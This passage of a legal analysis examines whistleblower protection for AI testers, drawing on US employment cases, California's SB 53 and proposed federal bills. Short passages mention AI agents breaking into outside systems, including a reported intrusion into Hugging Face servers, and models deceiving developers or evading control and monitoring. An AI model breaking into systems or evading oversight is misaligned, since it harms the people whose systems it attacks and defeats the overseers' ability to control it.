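George Geary sold pipe to the oil and gas industry for U.S. Steel for 14 years. He believed that a new casing for high-pressure use was inadequately tested and endangered anyone who used it. His superiors told him to "follow directions", but he took his concerns to a vice-president. He alleged that the company then re-evaluated the casing, withdrew it from the market and dismissed him in July 1967. U.S. Steel denied withdrawing it because of him, but his lawsuit had not reached trial, so the judges had to assume that his account was true.

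Geary still lost by four votes to three in the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania (*Geary v. United States Steel Corp*, 1974). The majority thought the most natural explanation for his dismissal was that he "had made a nuisance of himself" by going over his superiors' heads. He was a salesman who claimed no expertise in safety, and the judges thought most dismissed employees could say their intentions were good. They feared a flood of lawsuits would make employers hesitate to dismiss unsuitable staff.

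Geary's success in getting the defective casing withdrawn counted against him. He argued that selling it might have exposed the company to criminal or civil liability, but the majority called this speculation, particularly since the company had withdrawn the product. The majority also took the withdrawal as a sign that the company had not dismissed him out of spite. On this reasoning, an employee whose warning prevents the harm has a weaker claim than one whose employer ignores the warning. The dissenting opinion pointed out that employees have a legal duty to pass on important information about their work, so U.S. Steel might also have dismissed Geary for keeping quiet.

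The decision left some room to protect specialists, since the majority accepted that the power to dismiss is especially open to abuse when an employee has to exercise independent, expert judgement about product safety.

### Pierce and the drug with saccharin

Grace Pierce, a physician, directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho Pharmaceutical in New Jersey. In 1975 she was the only medical doctor on a team developing liquid loperamide to treat diarrhoea in infants, children and elderly people. The proposed formula contained saccharin, which some scientists suspected of causing cancer. The team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and a version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. But the others decided to go ahead with the original formula, apparently on instructions from the marketing division.

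Pierce refused to continue, saying the work would violate the Hippocratic oath. Her supervisor took her off the project, and she resigned because she believed the company was demoting her. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that she had lost her job over the dispute.

In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that an employee can sue if her dismissal is contrary to "a clear mandate of public policy". That policy can come from statutes, regulations, court decisions and, in certain instances, a professional code of ethics. A code that serves only the profession's interests would probably not be enough.

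Pierce lost because the majority found no clear mandate of public policy in the Hippocratic oath. The oath's promise never to do harm did not specifically forbid research on a drug that could not be given to patients until the FDA approved human tests. Pierce had also called saccharin controversial, not harmful, and her lawyer did not plan to prove that it was dangerous. The majority saw a difference of medical opinion and feared chaos if one doctor's conscience could decide whether research continued.

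Justice Morris Pashman of the Supreme Court of New Jersey agreed with the new rule but thought Pierce should have a trial. He cited more detailed medical codes, including the Declaration of Helsinki on human experiments. He pointed out that Pierce had refused only to take part herself, and that Ortho had continued the work with other staff. He asked whether she should have waited until the first infant was about to receive a drug with 44 times the saccharin concentration permitted in a soft drink.

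Pashman had the better argument about timing, because a warning is most useful before anyone is at risk. He also doubted that the FDA would have learned of the safer alternative. The majority's point about evidence is harder to answer, because a doctor who will not say that a product is probably harmful gives a court little reason to prefer her judgement to her colleagues'.

### Mariani and the accountants' rule

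Diana Mariani, a certified public accountant, worked for Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Colorado, a health insurer. She complained about several of its accounting practices and testified that her supervisor threatened to dismiss her if she could not put figures on the benefits of a planned merger. She could not find any benefits. The company dismissed her in February 1991, citing a restructuring.

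In *Rocky Mount. Hosp. & Med. Serv. v. Mariani* (1996), the Supreme Court of Colorado held that Rule 7.3 of the state accountancy board, on which Mariani relied, was a clear enough statement of public policy, and ordered a new trial. Under the rule, accountants may not knowingly misrepresent facts or subordinate their judgement to others. The court accepted professional codes as a source of public policy only if the provision serves the public, goes beyond technical matters and gives clear guidance on how to act. Courts must also weigh the public interest against the employer's need to make legitimate business decisions.

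The accountants' rule was much more precise than the Hippocratic oath, and it had legal force. The legislature had created the board to maintain professional standards. Because the board could discipline anyone who broke its rules, Mariani could have lost her livelihood by obeying her employer.

Her case is less helpful to someone whose managers simply ignore a warning. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Colorado, has summarised the state's law as generally requiring that the employer directed the employee to violate a specific law or professional code, or forbade her to do certain things, such as performing a public duty. A professional duty to notify the authorities might therefore help an engineer whose managers had ordered her not to.

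States also disagree about what counts as public policy. According to *Preventing the Professional's Impossible Choice*, a law review article, some courts accept only criminal law.

### Which codes count in California

*Green*, a case about aircraft parts, established that in California the public policy behind a dismissal claim must rest on a constitution, a statute or a regulation that carries out a statute. The California Supreme Court has sorted successful claims into four groups, in which the employee refused to break a statute, performed a statutory duty, exercised a legal right or reported a violation. A warning about lawful conduct fits none of these easily. The judges defend the limit partly by arguing that employers need fair notice of what could make them liable.

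In California, a professional code can support a claim of dismissal against public policy if it has the force of law. In *General Dynamics v. Superior Court* (1994), the California Supreme Court let an in-house lawyer sue if his employer had dismissed him for following a mandatory professional rule. The State Bar had adopted its rules under a statute, and they bound every lawyer in the state. The court gave weaker protection to lawyers who did something the rules merely allowed, so protection for a warning depends partly on whether the profession requires or only permits it.

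California's regulations let licensed engineers disclose confidential information when they discover a hazard in their field that may threaten the public. The rule does not mention a breach of law, so it may be the closest California comes to a professional danger test. But it only permits disclosure, and it covers only licence holders.

### The tester without a licence

The tester almost certainly holds no such licence, because no state licenses AI researchers as a profession. Most of them also answer to no disciplinary body. If she belongs to the ACM, its code supports her warning, but the code is not based on a statute, so a California court would probably not treat it as public policy.

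In version A, where the company is about to release the model, the tester could argue that California forbids attacks on computer networks and that releasing a tool for such attacks undermines that policy. She could cite *Green*, where the court held that a supplier could undermine the policy behind aviation regulations even though they required manufacturers such as Boeing, not their suppliers, to set up inspection systems. The argument is weak because those regulations concerned the inspections that Green carried out, whereas a law against hacking doesn't govern how a developer tests its models.

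Her company could also cite *Jennings v. Marralle* (1994), in which the California Supreme Court refused to apply the policy against age discrimination to small employers that the legislature had exempted. It would argue that the legislature deliberately set the threshold in its 2025 AI law, and that a danger of about 30 deaths falls below it.

She would have a somewhat better chance in a state whose courts accept professional codes. She has the safety expertise that Geary lacked. Unlike Pierce, she has test results that point to deaths, and no regulator has to approve the release. But the ACM's statement that whistleblowing "may be necessary" leaves the decision to her, so a judge might not find a clear mandate in it. Her managers would describe the dispute as a difference of opinion between experts, as Ortho did. In version B, they could add that nobody outside the company could use the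 model, much as Ortho could not give its drug to patients without the FDA's permission.

### Should AI have a licensed profession?

Some people want AI development to become a profession in the legal sense. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposes that engineers who build commercial AI products should need a licence, develop technical standards together and discipline one another. In 2024, BCS, the British professional body for computing, recommended that everyone in a high-stakes AI job be a registered professional who meets independent standards.

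If California's legislature created a licensing board for AI and the board adopted the engineers' duty to notify an authority, the tester could cite a rule with legal force. Her company would also find it harder to replace her with someone willing to keep quiet, because any licensed replacement would have the same duty.

One objection is that the science is too unsettled to define competent practice. The ACM made a similar argument in 1999, when it opposed licensing software engineers as premature. American licensing boards introduced a software engineering exam in 2013 anyway, but ended it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it. AI methods change faster than most software practices, so an exam could soon be out of date. The objection is a good argument against testing technical knowledge, but a much weaker one against a duty to notify an authority when managers overrule a warning about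 deaths, because an engineer can carry out that duty without an agreed theory of how models work.

Licensing could also keep people out of the field, because large developers could pay for training and legal advice more easily than start-ups, universities or volunteers who publish open models. A legislature could reduce this problem by licensing only the staff who approve the release of the most capable models, but the tester would then need to be one of them to be protected.

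Capture, in which an industry gains control of the body meant to oversee it, may be the most serious risk. Few people understand frontier models well, and many of them work for the companies a board would have to discipline. In the BART case, the engineers' society was at first the dismissed men's strongest supporter but later withdrew, apparently because too many of its members worked for the contractors. A board with public members and its own budget might resist such pressure better, but it would still need technical advice.

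A duty to warn can also discourage people from finding out about dangers. The economist Griffin Edwards (2014) compared American states before and after they adopted duties like the one in *Tarasoff*, and estimated that mandatory duties to warn increased homicides by about 5%. He suggested that patients may hide violent thoughts or therapists may avoid dangerous patients. This is one statistical study of a very different profession, but AI managers could react similarly by giving testers less information or ordering fewer tests.

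Individuals who have a duty to report hazards also need protection against dismissal. Otherwise the tester could be fired for a report she had to make to keep her licence. The guidance on section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act partly solves this by letting an employee meet her duty through a company reporting procedure.

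## American whistleblower laws written for AI

California does not license AI researchers, so the tester has to look for protection in the state's employment statutes. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code covers nearly every employee and uses the illegality test. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers a small group of employees at AI companies and uses a danger test so narrow that it leaves out most dangers.

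### California's general statute

Section 1102.5 forbids employers from retaliating against an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. She may disclose that information to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate.

The text, which FindLaw reproduces, would help the tester a good deal if she could name a law. It applies whether or not reporting is part of her job, so the company could not defend itself by arguing that finding dangers was her job. It also forbids an employer to punish someone because it suspects she is about to report or because a relative has reported. A court can make the employer pay her legal fees, and she can receive a civil penalty of up to $10,000.

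But the tester knows of no violation. The state's official workplace notice, the State of California's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, repeats the condition. It explains that employees may report a broken rule, but it doesn't mention dangers that no rule covers.

An employee who accurately reports lawbreaking could also lose her protection if she attaches source code, because the section does not apply when an employer acts against someone for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets.

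### Who counts under SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, imposes duties on AI companies and protects some of their staff. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which gives the full text, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, but the ban on retaliation applies to all frontier developers.

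SB 53 protects a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Some other laws let an employer object that a safety specialist who reports a danger is only doing her job, whereas SB 53 protects only employees who have that kind of job. The tester almost certainly qualifies, but an engineer who trains models might not. Gantt cites a critic who points out that the definition also excludes contractors, consultants and external auditors. Employees outside the definition can still use section 1102.5 to report that their company has broken SB 53, but not to report a danger.

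### What counts as a danger

Under SB 53, a covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The federal and New York tests use similar wording, but SB 53 also requires that the danger result from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute significantly to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

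The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

1. giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
2. carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
3. evading the control of its developer or user

The Act excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form elsewhere, and risks from the federal government's lawful activity. The second exclusion could matter to staff whose company works for the Defense Department.

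Gantt gives the hypothetical example of an employee who warned early on that some AI models can induce emotional attachment in users and contribute to psychotic episodes. The definition misses this danger. The harm could affect far more than 50 people, but it would not come from a single incident, and none of the three listed behaviours describes it.

Most of the Act's company duties concern "frontier models", but its employee provisions refer to "foundation models", a category with no minimum amount of computation. A covered employee can therefore report a catastrophic risk from one of her company's smaller models.

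### Recipients, agreements and remedies

A covered employee may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list leaves out journalists, state legislators and the Office of Emergency Services, although companies must send their incident reports to that office. The Attorney General may pass her report to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies, but the public cannot obtain it through a records request.

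Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send the employee monthly updates on the investigation and show the reports to officers and directors every quarter, except to anyone a report accuses. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause. Someone with an honest but poorly supported fear could therefore lose her job if the company worked out who she was.

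SB 53 is stricter about silencing agreements than most American laws. A frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract that prevents a protected disclosure, so signing the contract is itself a breach, much as under the SEC's Rule 21F-17. The Act protects only disclosures to the listed recipients, so it does not stop agreements that bar employees from speaking publicly, although Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), an article by two whistleblower lawyers, describes it as doing so. Enforcement of the ban depends largely on an employee going to court, because the Act's penalties of up to $1 million apply only to the company duties.

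A whistleblower who sues for retaliation has to show that her report contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. A judge can issue a temporary order protecting her if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the order stays in force during an appeal. The judge must also consider whether her treatment would deter her colleagues from speaking up.

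The two lawyers criticise SB 53 for not expressly authorising compensation for lost earnings or distress. But an employee who met its conditions could probably also claim for dismissal against public policy and seek ordinary damages. Such a claim needs a constitutional or statutory basis, which is now supplied by SB 53, which also preserves every other remedy in state law.

### Why the law is so narrow

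*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Earlier versions of the bill had counted contractors and unpaid advisers as employees. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, the latest amendments were printed only late the week before, so some groups might not have had time to reconsider their positions.

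Supporters can reply that a narrow law could pass. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A year later, SB 53 passed the state senate by 29 votes to 8 and the assembly by 45 to 7, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Anthropic supported it. Two industry groups opposed it, and three others, including the state's Chamber of Commerce, said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it.

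This explains the light duties on companies better than the narrow protection for employees. SB 1047's critics objected to its mandates, but protecting more employees does not require a company to test, publish or delay anything. Bullock and Arnold wrote in June 2025, before the late amendments, that even commentators who usually favour light regulation had welcomed SB 53's whistleblower provisions. Developers lobbied against such provisions in other bills because of trade secrets, so a broader version might have met more resistance. But the bill would probably still have become law if the legislature had kept contractors in it.

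### Duties to report incidents

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reports that no federal law generally requires AI companies to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. A company that finds something alarming in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone. Members of Congress have introduced a bill that would require reports of behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

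In California, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The Act lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
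- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the last can occur before anyone is harmed. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, no injuries were reported, so the Act may have required a report only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI in this way. Section 8(e) of the federal chemicals law requires much more, because it also covers risks that have not yet caused an accident.

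SB 53 comes closest to that approach for models that companies use internally. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months.

In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues credit SB 53 with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois. Both take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with revenue above $500 million to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

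The RAISE Act has no whistleblower chapter like California's, but New York employees already have section 740 of the Labor Law, which protects reports of danger as well as lawbreaking. Illinois employees likewise have their state's general Whistleblower Act, so they do not depend on SB 315. For reports of a lawful hazard that might kill 30 people, New York and Illinois offer more protection than California, although the two lawyers writing for Bloomberg Government called California's law the "high-water mark" of state protection.

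California's SB 53 also overrides local rules, adopted from the start of 2025 onwards, on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A Californian city therefore could not regulate that risk as Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated recombinant DNA research in 1977, in the early years of biotechnology.

### Can a report of non-compliance raise a hazard?

SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. Breaking a voluntary safety promise used to be lawful in itself, but a large developer that breaks its own framework now faces a penalty of up to $1 million. Any of its employees can report the breach under section 1102.5, and covered employees can also report it under SB 53.

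Other duties give employees more to report. Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It must not make a materially false or misleading statement about such risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. An employee whose alarming results were missing from the summary could report the omission, as she could under the EU's AI Act if the results were missing from the test records.

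The method has limits. The framework has to address only catastrophic risk, so a company may leave out smaller dangers. The company also writes the framework, and a vague document is hard to breach. It can change the rules later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices California still has to make. A more detailed framework would give employees more breaches to report.

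### The tester under SB 53

Suppose the tester sends her memo to California's Attorney General. In version A, where the company is about to release the model, her estimate of about 30 deaths falls short of the Act's threshold of "more than 50". But the Act's test is foreseeable and material risk, not the most likely toll. She would therefore have an argument if her evidence supported a range that went above 50, but not if she thinks 30 is near the upper limit.

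If the toll were 300, the hazard would pass the threshold but might still not match any of the listed behaviours. She fears that the model would help a human attacker disable hospital networks. If the attacker chose the targets, read the results and gave each command, the model would be acting under human oversight. Getting round the model's safeguards would not count as the model evading control either, because it would be doing what its user wanted. SB 53 covers expert-level help with a nerve agent but not with a cyberattack.

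But she would have a strong case if the attacker could type one instruction and leave the model to find the hospitals, break in and shut down their systems. This is realistic, since AI agents have already broken into outside systems without anyone directing each step. Her protection could depend on whether she tested the model's ability to finish an attack alone, so she should record the result if she did.

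In version B, the company uses the model only internally. SB 53 covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so her claim does not fail just because the model stays inside the company. With 30 deaths, her claim fails again. With 300, she would have to show a foreseeable way for the model to carry out the attack, for instance if a thief copied its weights or it escaped from a test. Evidence of poor security would help her more than the hospital results alone.

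### The federal proposals

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with five senators from both parties. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical provisions as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The same month, members of the House published a draft of the much larger Great American AI Act. The table compares California's law with Grassley's 2025 bill.

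| | SB 53 (in force) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors, if the employer paid them |
| Dangers covered | Catastrophic risks only | Failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger |
| Other reports covered | Breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of federal law involving AI, and security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced model |
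| Recipients outside the company | The Attorney General or a federal authority | Regulators, law enforcement, and members or committees of Congress |
| Silencing agreements | The company may not sign or enforce them | They cannot remove the employee's rights |
| Compulsory arbitration | Not mentioned | The company cannot insist on it |
| Remedies | Court orders and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |
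| Loss of shares | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The federal bill's test for danger sets no minimum number of deaths and does not list particular kinds of attack. Groups supporting the bill wrote that earlier disclosures were often about conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal", according to a Grassley press release on Capitol Releases. Strictly, though, the bill protects a report of the company's failure "to appropriately respond" to a danger, not a report of the danger itself. A company could answer that it had considered the warning and disagreed, but the employee would need only a reasonable belief that this response was inadequate.

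The 2025 bill already covers contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the defence amendment with extending protection to them. The bill's more important limit is that it defines an employer as someone who pays the person for work. Outside researchers who test models without pay therefore have no protection, and a developer can suspend their accounts if it dislikes their findings. An evaluator paid by her own organisation would probably also lack protection from the developer, because it is not her employer.

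**Agreements.** Under the federal bill, no contract can waive an employee's rights. Sayidali and colleagues would like the bill to forbid silencing agreements outright, but it does not. California's ban on signing such agreements is stronger, although it protects fewer kinds of report.

The bill also protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure, which could cause problems when a warning reveals a trade secret. Federal immunity for confidentially disclosing trade secrets requires a suspected violation of law. The bill calls a failure to respond to danger an "AI violation", but it does not make that failure illegal. An employer could therefore argue that revealing a trade secret to warn about a lawful hazard was not a lawful act. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to every report the bill protects.

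**Arbitration.** Many American employees sign agreements to settle disputes before a private arbitrator. The federal bill would bar companies from using such an agreement to keep a retaliation claim out of the Labor Department or the courts. SB 53 does not address arbitration, and federal law limits what states can do about it.

**Shares.** The bill forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which might cover cancelling a former employee's shares. Sayidali and colleagues think the text is unclear on this and propose a sentence naming such cancellation as retaliation. Employees of private companies often depend on their employer to arrange sales of their shares, so the company can put pressure on them even without cancelling any.

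Double back pay could make up for some of this. According to the pay figures Ganz and Koch cite, the median salary for Anthropic engineers is roughly $240,000 to $310,000 a year without equity. Doubling that gives $480,000 to $620,000, close to a full year's pay including shares. Double back pay would not replace shares that someone had earned over several years, as Daniel Kokotajlo had.

The bill appears to allow employees up to six years to sue, but they must first complain to the Labor Department. It borrows the procedure for those complaints from an aviation whistleblower law, which allows only 90 days to file. An employee who relied on the longer period could lose her claim. If the department has not decided a complaint within 180 days, the employee may take the case to federal court, with a jury.

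The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) puts whistleblower protections in the same subtitle as transparency and independent verification. Sayidali and colleagues consider it, with some reservation, a step forward. They say all three proposals use a reasonable-belief standard, protect internal and external reports, and keep disputes out of compulsory arbitration, but have the same gaps on silencing agreements, unpaid testers and shares. AIWI similarly found that the Grassley bill meets most requirements for strong legislation, and proposed five categories of amendments. The two assessments are not independent, since AIWI's founder helped write both the article and the comparative research.

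### Where the proposals stand

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The Grassley bill went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee on the day he introduced it (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Bullock and Arnold thought in 2025 that it was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, though they warned that federal legislation is generally hard to pass.

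The defence bill offered a better chance because Congress passes one every year. But senators file far more amendments than they adopt. For 23 June alone, the Congressional Record lists more than 100 submitted amendments as "ordered to lie on the table", meaning they were available for a later vote. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, but only a committee had approved the Senate's.

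The two chambers had not published a final text by early December. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists the House's documents but no agreed version. On 3 December, lawmakers were still seeking President Trump's approval for chip export controls that might go into the bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Negotiators could still add the whistleblower provisions or leave them out.

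The Great American AI Act was still a draft when Sayidali and colleagues discussed it in August. In October, Politico published another bill, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress as its own proposal. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the bill would override some state laws and that Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording, which it called "not precise enough". If a federal law overrode SB 53's employment provisions without replacing them, Californian testers would lose the little protection they have gained.

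### The tester under the federal bill

If Congress passed the Grassley bill as written, the tester could report the danger whether it threatened 30 deaths or 300. In version A, she could send her memo to a regulator, a law enforcement agency or a member of Congress. It would not matter whether a human directed the attack. She would have to show she reasonably believed that the danger was substantial and specific and that her managers had not responded appropriately. Her test results would support the first point, and a record of why her managers overruled her would be her best evidence on the second. Her case would be weaker if they had commissioned a careful second review before rejecting her conclusion.

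In version B, the danger may look remote because an attacker would first have to obtain the model, but the federal bill gives her another way to report it. If poor security could let someone steal the model, and the model's performance was at least comparable to the state of the art, she could report the security lapse without proving that anyone would die. She would need some evidence about the company's security, which a tester may not have. Without it, she would have to argue, as in New York, that internal use alone posed a substantial and specific danger.
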